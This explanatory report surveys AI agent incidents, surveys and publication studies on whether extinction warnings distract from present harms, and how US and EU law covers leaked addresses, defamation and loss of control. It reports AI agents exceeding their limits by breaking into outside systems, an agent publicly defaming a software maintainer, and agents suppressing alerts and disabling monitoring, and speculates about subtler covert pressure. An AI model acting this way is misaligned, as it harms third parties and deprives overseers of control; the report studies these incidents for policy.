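Repeating the same test gives a better idea of how often such incidents happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that AISI gave to Claude Mythos 5. The exercise used a simulated network, but AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate for this test could be from about 11% to 35%.

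Another search produced a far lower number. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, about one per 120 million transcripts.

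Most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything. Anthropic had earlier found three of the four incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 47,000. The four incidents also differ from Rathbun's attack because Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

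The three rates range from one in five to one in 120 million because they count different kinds of behaviour and different opportunities for it. None of them measures how likely an agent is to retaliate against a software maintainer after a rejection. The two lowest could also be underestimates if the scans missed incidents. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts that turned out to include the fourth incident, and its later search relied on Claude to review Claude's behaviour.

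Even a careful test may not match how a model behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter. In a recent study, OpenAI found that models with a strong tendency to "metagame", or reason about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. People who worry that models behave well only under observation would have expected the opposite. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even when they gave the wrong rate for real use.

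### What a more capable agent might do

Rathbun's attack was so clumsy that comparing the agent to an early version of a dangerous superintelligence could support either side. Rathbun posted the link where Shambaugh and the other maintainers would see it, made mistakes they could easily check, and still did not get its code accepted. A more capable agent might have realised that insulting a volunteer was unlikely to work and written a polite appeal instead. If it cared only about getting its way, it might have found a subtler form of pressure, or acted through an account that nobody could connect to the rejected code.

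Which of these would happen depends on what the more capable agent was trying to achieve, and one episode involving an unknown mixture of models cannot show what that would be. Rathbun was easy to stop, but it had no apparent plan for staying online, so its case does not show that a stronger agent would also be easy to stop.

Case reports may also become less reliable as agents improve. People learned about Rathbun because it attacked Shambaugh openly, and about the Philadelphia tip because Claude left a transcript that Anthropic could search. An agent that concealed its actions would be reported less often, so METR's caution about falling rates of bad behaviour applies to incident counts too.

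## Surveys and publication counts on whether one concern crowds out the other

Police officers, reporters and regulators have limited time for incidents like these, and many AI ethics researchers think warnings about extinction use up some of it. Nature's 2023 editorial brought this claim, the distraction hypothesis, to a wide audience. The editors compared such warnings to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues, a line Price objected to.

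In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care among the harms that get overlooked. They complain that corporate labs justify their talk of extinction with poor research that "misdirect[s] regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Hanna is director of research at DAIR, and Bender, a linguist, co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots". Bender made much the same argument to the BBC in May 2026, citing environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

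Warnings about extinction crowd out present harms only if those harms get less attention than they would have without the warnings. Attention is limited, and Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* adds that people take cues from each other about what to attend to, so a whole society can end up looking at the same thing. But this doesn't show that crowding out happens, because someone who spends an evening reading about superintelligence might otherwise have read about leaked addresses or watched a football match. They may also become more suspicious of AI in general and read about the addresses the next day.

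Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break down the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Such talk supposedly does this by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, turning public discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes anything away from present problems.

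Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this growth, and it may also explain why more people began to worry about extinction. Some of the new money could pay for work on present harms. Risto Uuk, one of the team, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but asking for causal evidence is fair regardless of who asks. Still, a lack of such evidence does not show that the hypothesis is false.

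Distraction could affect public opinion, research, or the money and time that governments and funders devote to a problem. An effect on one doesn't necessarily carry over to the others. For example, voters might worry about leaked addresses as much as ever while a regulator moves its privacy staff to another project. Only the effect on public opinion has been tested directly in an experiment.

### Headlines about extinction

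Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening passage, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in people's answers would reflect the subject and not the writing.

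The participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they said how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows the estimated effect of the extinction headlines on these ratings.

| Rating | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
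|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | Not reported | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | Not reported | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

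The p-values are adjusted for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and 69 tests at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false positives on average even if none of the effects existed.

If the distraction hypothesis held for individuals, the effects on concern about immediate harm would be negative. Five of the six are positive, though only the one in Study 1 is clearly different from zero. Reading about extinction may have made some people slightly more worried about AI in general.

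The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is so close to the conventional threshold of 0.05 that missing it does not refute the result. A better reason for doubt is that Study 3 did not repeat the result. Judging by its unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the true effect in Study 3 was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4, a range that excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2 but not a small one.

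Study 3 did not repeat Study 2 exactly, though. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated only one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, whereas the Americans in Study 3 rated all of them. Britons might have reacted differently, or the results might have depended on which statements people rated. Participants in Study 2 also rated immediate harms as somewhat more likely, which would partly offset their lower ratings of seriousness.

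In Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than an existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the two as about equally serious if they happened, which is a little surprising given that one of them is human extinction.

These experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about years of news coverage, because the headlines barely raised concern about existential risk and so had little chance to displace other concerns. Views of existential risk shifted by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and on the ten-point version of the same question in Study 3, the shift was not clearly different from zero after adjustment.

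Participants could also rate everything highly without giving anything up, as they must when attention is scarce. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the first two studies to rank outcomes, and they measured support for a petition on responsible AI, but they base their conclusion on the ratings.

All of this fieldwork took place between February and June 2024. Extinction has since become a much more common topic of conversation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a public argument in September 2026 over a post by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, which some people saw as a blunder and others as marketing before the company's share sale. A control group recruited now would already have read many such headlines, so the experiment might show smaller effects, or larger ones if people now find the warnings more believable.

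Newer surveys have not filled this gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Before and after the discussion, audience members answered questions about how large they thought the existential risk was, how confident they were, and how much priority it deserved. To test for distraction, the researchers would also have needed to ask about present harms and survey a similar group that had not attended.

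### Which messages make people want to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared the concerns directly by testing 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, a participant saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

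Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This format always ranks some theme last, so the result doesn't show that warnings about extinction fail to move people. It also doesn't show how hearing such a warning changes someone's concern about jobs, because every group heard one. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One odd message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, pulled down the mental health average.

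People's choices in a survey may not predict what they do, either. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw jobs as a political issue, and often felt that retraining was their own responsibility.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to mobilise the public on AI risk. In their paper, Trippenbach and colleagues argue for a strategy before they report the test that supports it. Campaigners would start with harms that people already care about, then turn that concern into rules, such as independent audits and safety tests before release, that would also help against a catastrophe. Casper similarly hopes that tools and laws will transfer. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that such campaigns could stall at shallow measures like age limits for chatbots.

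They take existential risk seriously themselves, so they had no obvious wish to find that it makes a poor slogan. But their plan depends on concrete harms making a better one, so they also had a reason to want that result.

If the result is right, concern about extinction is unlikely to be drawing public attention away from present-day harms. Search data support this, although Trippenbach and colleagues warn that such data are volatile. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when AI researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk, but they stayed very low compared with searches about suicides linked to chatbots. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with news of a teenager's suicide.

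Present-day harms from language models, such as a chatbot leaking someone's address, may lose more attention to problems outside AI than to misaligned superintelligence. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, unemployment and several other problems.

### Who writes papers with whom

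Crowding out seems more plausible in research than in opinion because researchers have limited working hours. Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied collaboration among safety and ethics researchers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They report that 83.1% of collaborations took place within one of the two fields.

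The divide looks much less sharp in their own table of authors. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 27% had written only about safety, 22% had written only about ethics, and the other 51% were "mixed".

If half of the authors are not specialists, it is hard to see how four in five collaborations could be between pure specialists. Two more of Roytburg and Miller's figures help to explain this. They report that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher stay within safety, and that 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher stay within ethics. These percentages imply that for every 100 collaborations within safety, there are about 36 between safety and ethics and about 77 within ethics. So 177 out of 213 collaborations, or 83.1%, are within one camp.

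The sum works out exactly with no collaborations involving mixed authors, so Roytburg and Miller almost certainly either left mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to one side. If they left them out, the 83.1% describes only the half of the authors who have worked on just one subject. If they assigned them to sides, many of the collaborations "within" a camp involve people who have worked on both subjects.

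The 51% figure probably overstates the overlap. A paper counts as mixed if it contains at least one keyword from each list, and an author counts as mixed after writing one such paper, even if their other nine papers are purely about safety. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed. The divide is still real, since random pairing of the pure authors would put only about half of their collaborations within one camp, but many authors have done at least a little of both.

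Roytburg and Miller also stress that the links between the two camps are fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the camps. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the figure was still 52.9%. For the top 5% of authors, it was 88.1% with the real labels and 86.4% with shuffled ones. Most of this fragility therefore comes from how scientists collaborate in general, with a few prolific people connecting many others, and has little to do with the dispute between the camps.

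A better sign of separation is that 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. The gap is noticeable, but it hardly amounts to isolation.

These conferences published 2,874 papers purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics. Together with the mixed papers, they made up about 6% of everything published there. Since the remaining 94% was on other topics, either field could have grown a great deal without taking authors from the other.

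### Four ways to treat the other field

Co-authors are only one kind of contact, because people can also read and answer each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored each of their papers from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how directly it addresses the other field's positions, and from 1 to 4 on integration, meaning how far it brings the two fields' ideas together. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high. This gives four modes:

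| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |

Papers in the confrontation mode try to discredit the other side. Only some of them make the distraction argument, so it is much rarer in research than its fame suggests. Papers in the coexistence mode present both sets of concerns without examining where they conflict. Bridging papers discuss the disagreements and look for problems the two sides can solve together.

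Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores can't show whether an omission is deliberate. A paper about filtering noise out of sensor data may leave out discrimination simply because it is off topic. A paper that cites the other field in passing also counts as disengaged, and 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers mention the other field at least once. The 95.4% of papers classed as disengaged therefore include many that are simply specialised.

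A language model, GPT-6 Luna, assigned the scores. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand and at first agreed with it only moderately. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement figure partly reflects how persuasive those reasons were. Scoring errors matter more for the three small groups than for the overall result, because moving ten papers into or out of the confrontation mode would change its size by almost a third.

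The same study found many problems that both fields work on:

- **Explaining decisions:** ethics researchers want a person to be able to understand and contest a decision, while safety researchers want to see what a model is doing internally.
- **Testing:** both fields worry that benchmarks do not measure what their designers say they measure.
- **Values:** both study how to find out what people want and how to make a system respect it.
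- **Privacy and data:** both work on removing information from a trained model, and on training models without exposing the people in the data.
- **Governance:** both want better audits and more coordination between countries.

Privacy work in either field could help someone whose phone number a model has memorised. A method for deleting that number might also help delete instructions for making a weapon. A paper on such a method could easily count as disengaged if it never discussed how ethics and safety relate.

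The clearest conflicts in the study are between particular safeguards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite work showing that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and a proof that making a model both private and robust is harder than achieving either goal alone. In such cases, progress on one problem can make another worse, even if both have plenty of money and attention. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend studying these conflicts systematically, which seems more useful than asking in general whether one field distracts from the other. None of the papers in their bridging group dealt with robustness against attack, compared with about a fifth of the disengaged papers.

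### Why separate fields need not be rivals

The scarcity of joint papers between AI safety and AI ethics does not show that one concern crowds out the other. The two fields have different origins and methods, and would probably publish few papers together even if each had unlimited money. Heart surgeons and dentists also rarely write papers together, because their work requires different training.

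Closely connected groups can also compete. Two friends in the same department can write papers together every year and then apply for the same job. A count of co-authors or citations would show a close relationship, even though only one of them can get the job. So neither the 83.1% nor the 95.4% is evidence for the distraction hypothesis, and lower figures would not have been evidence against it.

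Roytburg and Miller mention the distraction argument as a likely cause of the divide, but say they are not trying to settle whether it is correct. If they are right about the cause, the belief that the fields are rivals may keep researchers apart even if the fields are not competing for anything.

A proper test of crowding out would compare what people did with what they would have done otherwise. Suppose a foundation pays for ten new researchers on existential risk. If four of them would have worked on present harms, and nobody replaces them, the grant has displaced 0.4 present-harm researchers for each existential-risk researcher it added. If all ten would have worked on making AI more powerful, it has displaced none. Displacement could be negative if the new researchers attract students who go on to study present harms such as privacy violations.

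Nobody seems to have estimated this number. Researchers could compare universities that narrowly won a large safety grant with those that narrowly missed one, counting each group's papers, students and appointments in AI ethics over the following few years. It would be cheaper to ask people who recently joined either field what else they had seriously considered, though their memories might be unreliable.

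Concern about extinction does not seem to have taken over AI research as a whole. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". A worry that most researchers do not share is unlikely to be directing the whole field, though it could still absorb a large part of the money for AI risk.

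### Money and policy time

Crowding out should be easiest to see in budgets, because money spent on one concern can't be spent on the other. But there appears to be no published comparison of what governments, companies and foundations spent on present harms and on existential risk in 2025 or 2026. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave funding out of their analysis, although they think that funding and other political and economic pressures may be the main drivers of confrontation. Roytburg and Miller mention separate funding streams but don't measure them.

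The evidence from earlier years is thin. In August 2023, a few months after extinction warnings became front-page news, the Ford Foundation awarded more than $1 million each to DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League, which both work on present harms. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for similar work. Funding therefore did not stop immediately, but grants take months to arrange, and nobody knows whether these organisations would have received more without the warnings.

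Whether funding for existential risk takes money from work on present-day harms depends largely on where it comes from. If a donor would otherwise have funded pandemic research, AI ethics loses nothing when that donor chooses AI safety. If a government has a single budget for AI risks, spending more on one leaves less for the others. Price accepts that limited time and money force choices, but sees this as a reason to plan for both kinds of risk together, since specialists working separately may waste resources.

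Some events offer evidence on whether the two concerns compete for policymakers' time, but that evidence is mixed. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and it also dealt with discrimination, fraud and privacy. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once made the distraction argument, now says it was wrong. He thinks the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's efforts since the order, although they have generally been unwilling to work together.

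Two days after the order, Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth with harm to society, such as threats to democracy and fairness. This looks more like crowding out. The organisers said they chose this focus because other international bodies were already working on bias and misinformation. If so, the agenda reflected a division of labour. To check this, someone would have to find out whether those bodies lost time or staff because of the summit.

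Roytburg and Miller see the same division in official documents. They say that landmark international reports on AI safety concentrate on technical control and existential risk and largely neglect bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics ignores catastrophe. Their claim about the safety reports seems overstated, because the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which they cite, has sections on both bias and privacy. Even a document that covers just one subject is evidence of crowding out only if its writers would otherwise have covered the other.

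According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, policymakers then shifted their focus away from existential risk at the Paris summit in February 2025. Brookings welcomes the shift, arguing that resources are increasingly limited and that more urgent risks should take up most of policymakers' time, though it still wants them to understand the existential threat.

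The Paris summit provides a rough test of the distraction hypothesis. If existential risk had been taking time away from present harms, governments should have spent more time on present harms once they lost interest in existential risk, but they may have spent that time on neither. Trippenbach and colleagues expect that without strong public pressure, American policy will favour faster development over reducing risks of any kind, and they cite the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as an example. On that view, the preference for faster development works against both advocates for people with leaked addresses and advocates for controlling superintelligence.

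*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, also treats the institutional question as open. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals, but says they do not settle what happens to official agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts their results with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

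Someone could begin to answer the question by counting hearings, staff and enforcement actions on privacy and discrimination in several countries before and after the Paris summit in February 2025. But a new American administration took office weeks before the summit, so any change in its priorities could be mistaken for an effect of the summit.

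## What laws, lawsuits and company policies hold developers answerable for

Officials can act on a leaked address or a runaway agent only if a law covers it. The newest American laws on advanced AI cover only catastrophes and a few events close to them, and California officials concluded that the break-in at Hugging Face was not one of these. Older laws on privacy, defamation and consumer protection cover more kinds of harm. States and nonprofits are now using consumer law to try to restrict the development of stronger models.

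### Catastrophic risk in three state laws

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the first American safety law for frontier AI (the most advanced models). It followed a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York then copied most of SB 53 in the RAISE Act, and Illinois did the same in SB 315.

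All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They also share a definition of "catastrophic risk". In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

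- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than this kind of AI model. It also excludes lawful federal activity, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

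A high death toll is therefore not enough to meet the definition. If a chatbot gave out addresses to a man who then murdered 60 people, the definition would not cover the killings, because giving out addresses is not on its list. The exclusion for public information would probably apply too if a data broker was already selling the addresses. The definition is also limited to a "single incident", which excludes the gradual route to catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes, in which many smaller harms weaken a society.

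Developers have to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", which can be much smaller than a catastrophe. It means any of these events:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
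- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definitions. The laws differ more in enforcement, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The figure for California's maximum penalty comes from the law firm O'Melveny.

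| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
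| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them for breaking it. Because each company writes its own framework, it has a lot of influence over the standard it must meet. The laws list ten topics for the framework, including the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight, but they don't set how much risk is acceptable. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law, not whether its model is safe. An auditor is not allowed to have a financial stake in the developer or a fee that depends on its findings.

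### The break-in that nobody had to report

OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July, and nothing suggests they caused a billion dollars of damage, so only the clause on deception could apply. In an analysis of the incident, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, called it "far from clear" whether any of the three laws would have required a report.

The clause's exception for tests may not apply, because the agents were taking a hacking test, which was not obviously designed to elicit deception of OpenAI. But someone would still have to show that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, and that this demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's emergency office decided that the hack fell short of this. Its deputy director, Jonathan Snow, testified at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold",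 Mission Local reported.

The details came out because OpenAI and outside investigators published them. A report to the state might not have told the public much, because SB 53 exempts such reports from public-records requests and provides only for a yearly anonymized summary, starting in January 2027. According to California's later lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That seems to fit the clause on deception better than the break-in does, but outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI reported it to the state.

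Waiting for an injury is a reasonable rule for a product that a company can recall, but a poor one for a system whose first serious failure might be permanent, because developers and governments would have to learn from near misses. The Institute for Law & AI makes the related point that real incidents could help settle political and factual disagreements about the technology.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That description would closely fit the break-in. On 18 November, California published its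 own recommendations, including safety standards and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

Without an amendment, the gap may last. SB 53 requires a state department to review each year how the law defines a frontier model and the developers it covers, but not how it defines a critical safety incident. New York's new AI office can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act, though its first report is not due until 2028.

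### Systemic risk and private addresses in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a broader term, "systemic risk", for risks that come from the most capable general-purpose models and can spread at scale. Such risks must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

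Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. The four named risks resemble those on the American list, except that no American state law of this kind mentions manipulation.

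The larger difference is in what counts as an incident. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, even if nobody is hurt. Data protection is one of those rights, so a chatbot that gives out home addresses might cause a serious incident under the Act but not a reportable one under California law. Regulators probably don't want a separate report for every leaked address, but the Act's wording rules this out less firmly than the American definitions do.

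The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people more directly. A home address is personal data even when it is already public, and a company needs a legal basis to process it. The person can object, ask for erasure and claim compensation, and regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Erasure works best when the developer stores the address. If the chatbot looks it up on the web each time, the developer can keep it out of answers, but the broker's copy stays online.

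No general American privacy law gives the same protection. California's consumer privacy act largely exempts information lawfully taken from government records, the source of much of what people-search brokers sell. Illinois lets victims of doxxing sue, but only if the person who published the details intended them to be used to harm or harass. A stalker might meet that test, but it is hard to apply to a chatbot that gives an address to anyone who asks, or to the company that neglected to stop it.

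### False accusations

A correct address can't be defamatory, because defamation requires a false statement of fact. The statement must also reach someone other than its subject, and in American law a private person usually has to show that the defendant was at least negligent.

Mark Walters, a radio host, failed to meet these requirements when he sued OpenAI after a journalist received a ChatGPT response stating that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users about mistakes, and Walters had not shown negligence by OpenAI or any actual loss.

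MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh would make a stronger case in one respect, since it appeared on a public blog and some readers sided with the agent. The case would be weaker because courts often treat accusations of prejudice as opinion, so a claim would have to rest on the factual errors. Shambaugh would also need to identify the operator or show that a model provider was at fault for words that an unknown person's personality file may have encouraged.

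California law bars a defendant who developed an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). This removes one defense, but it does not prove fault or identify an anonymous operator. New York's RAISE Act leaves large developers free to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible, though it keeps every duty they have under other laws.

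### What the companies promise

The leading companies cover these harms in two kinds of document. A safety framework describes what the company will do if a model becomes dangerously capable, and a usage policy lists what customers may not do with the model. In the 2025 versions, the two kinds of document treat present harms differently. Companies revise these documents often, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to a safety framework within 30 days.

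| Company | Main dangers in its 2025 safety framework | Relevant rules for users |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | No violating people's privacy, no harassment |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | No compromising people's privacy, no harassment or defamation |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that might undermine human control | No violating people's privacy or tracking them without consent, no harassment (rules set by Google) |

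The framework and the rules for users both cover weapons and cyberattacks, because a user can ask for help with them. A model's own attempt to escape control belongs in the framework, since there may be no user to blame. Only the rules for users cover leaked addresses and defamation.

That placement makes the user responsible for a harm the company may be better able to prevent. A user who asks for an ex-partner's address to stalk them breaks the rules, and the company can close the user's account. But nobody broke a usage rule when Gemini and ChatGPT gave out a Spanish engineer's phone number as a pharmacy's. The companies do train their models to protect privacy, as the refusals in Futurism's test suggest, but neither kind of document makes a leaked address trigger the reviews and delays that a dangerous capability does.

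The frameworks also set their own thresholds for how severe a disaster must be. OpenAI's 2025 version covered harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that killed 60 people would fall far below that threshold but above the one in SB 53. The law should therefore push OpenAI to plan for smaller disasters than it had chosen to, though not for harms as small as a leaked address.

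### Three cases

The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents uses a looser test than any of these laws. An event is an "incident" if an AI system's development, use or malfunction has led to harm, and a "hazard" if it could plausibly lead to harm. Violations of rights count as harm, which is why the monitor lists Grok's disclosures as an incident. Software generated that assessment, which has no legal force.

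The table shows how each instrument applies to three cases: a chatbot gives out a private person's address, an agent publishes a damaging falsehood, and a developer loses control of a powerful system. The entries assume no other crime is involved.

| Instrument | Leaked address | Defamation by an agent | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Not covered | Not covered | Reportable if it injures someone, causes a catastrophe or involves serious deception of the developer |
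| EU AI Act and code of practice | Possibly a serious incident | Possibly a serious incident | Covered as a systemic risk |
| GDPR | Covered | Partly covered, because personal data must be accurate | Covered only if it exposes personal data |
| American privacy and doxxing laws | Often not covered if the address is public and nobody meant harm | Mostly irrelevant | Mostly irrelevant |
| Defamation law | Not covered if the address is correct | Covered if the victim can find and prove fault | Not covered |
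| Companies' 2025 safety frameworks | Not covered | Not covered | Partly covered, most explicitly by Google DeepMind |
| Companies' usage policies | Covers a user with a bad purpose | Covers an operator who orders it | Not covered if no user caused it |
| OECD monitor | Incident | Incident if it harms the person | Hazard if it could plausibly cause harm, incident once it does |

In the United States, developers face almost no liability when a model leaks someone's address. The frontier AI laws don't cover it, the privacy laws exempt public records, and the doxxing laws require malicious intent. Existing law fits defamation better in principle, but the victim may have nobody to sue. Loss of control is subject to the most rules, but the American ones can fail to cover an escape that harms nobody if the developer's own tests weren't designed to detect it.

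The table omits consumer protection and public nuisance laws because they are so flexible that the parties to current lawsuits are disputing whether they cover each case.

### The states' suits over harm to users

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists the suit's legal grounds as deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation.

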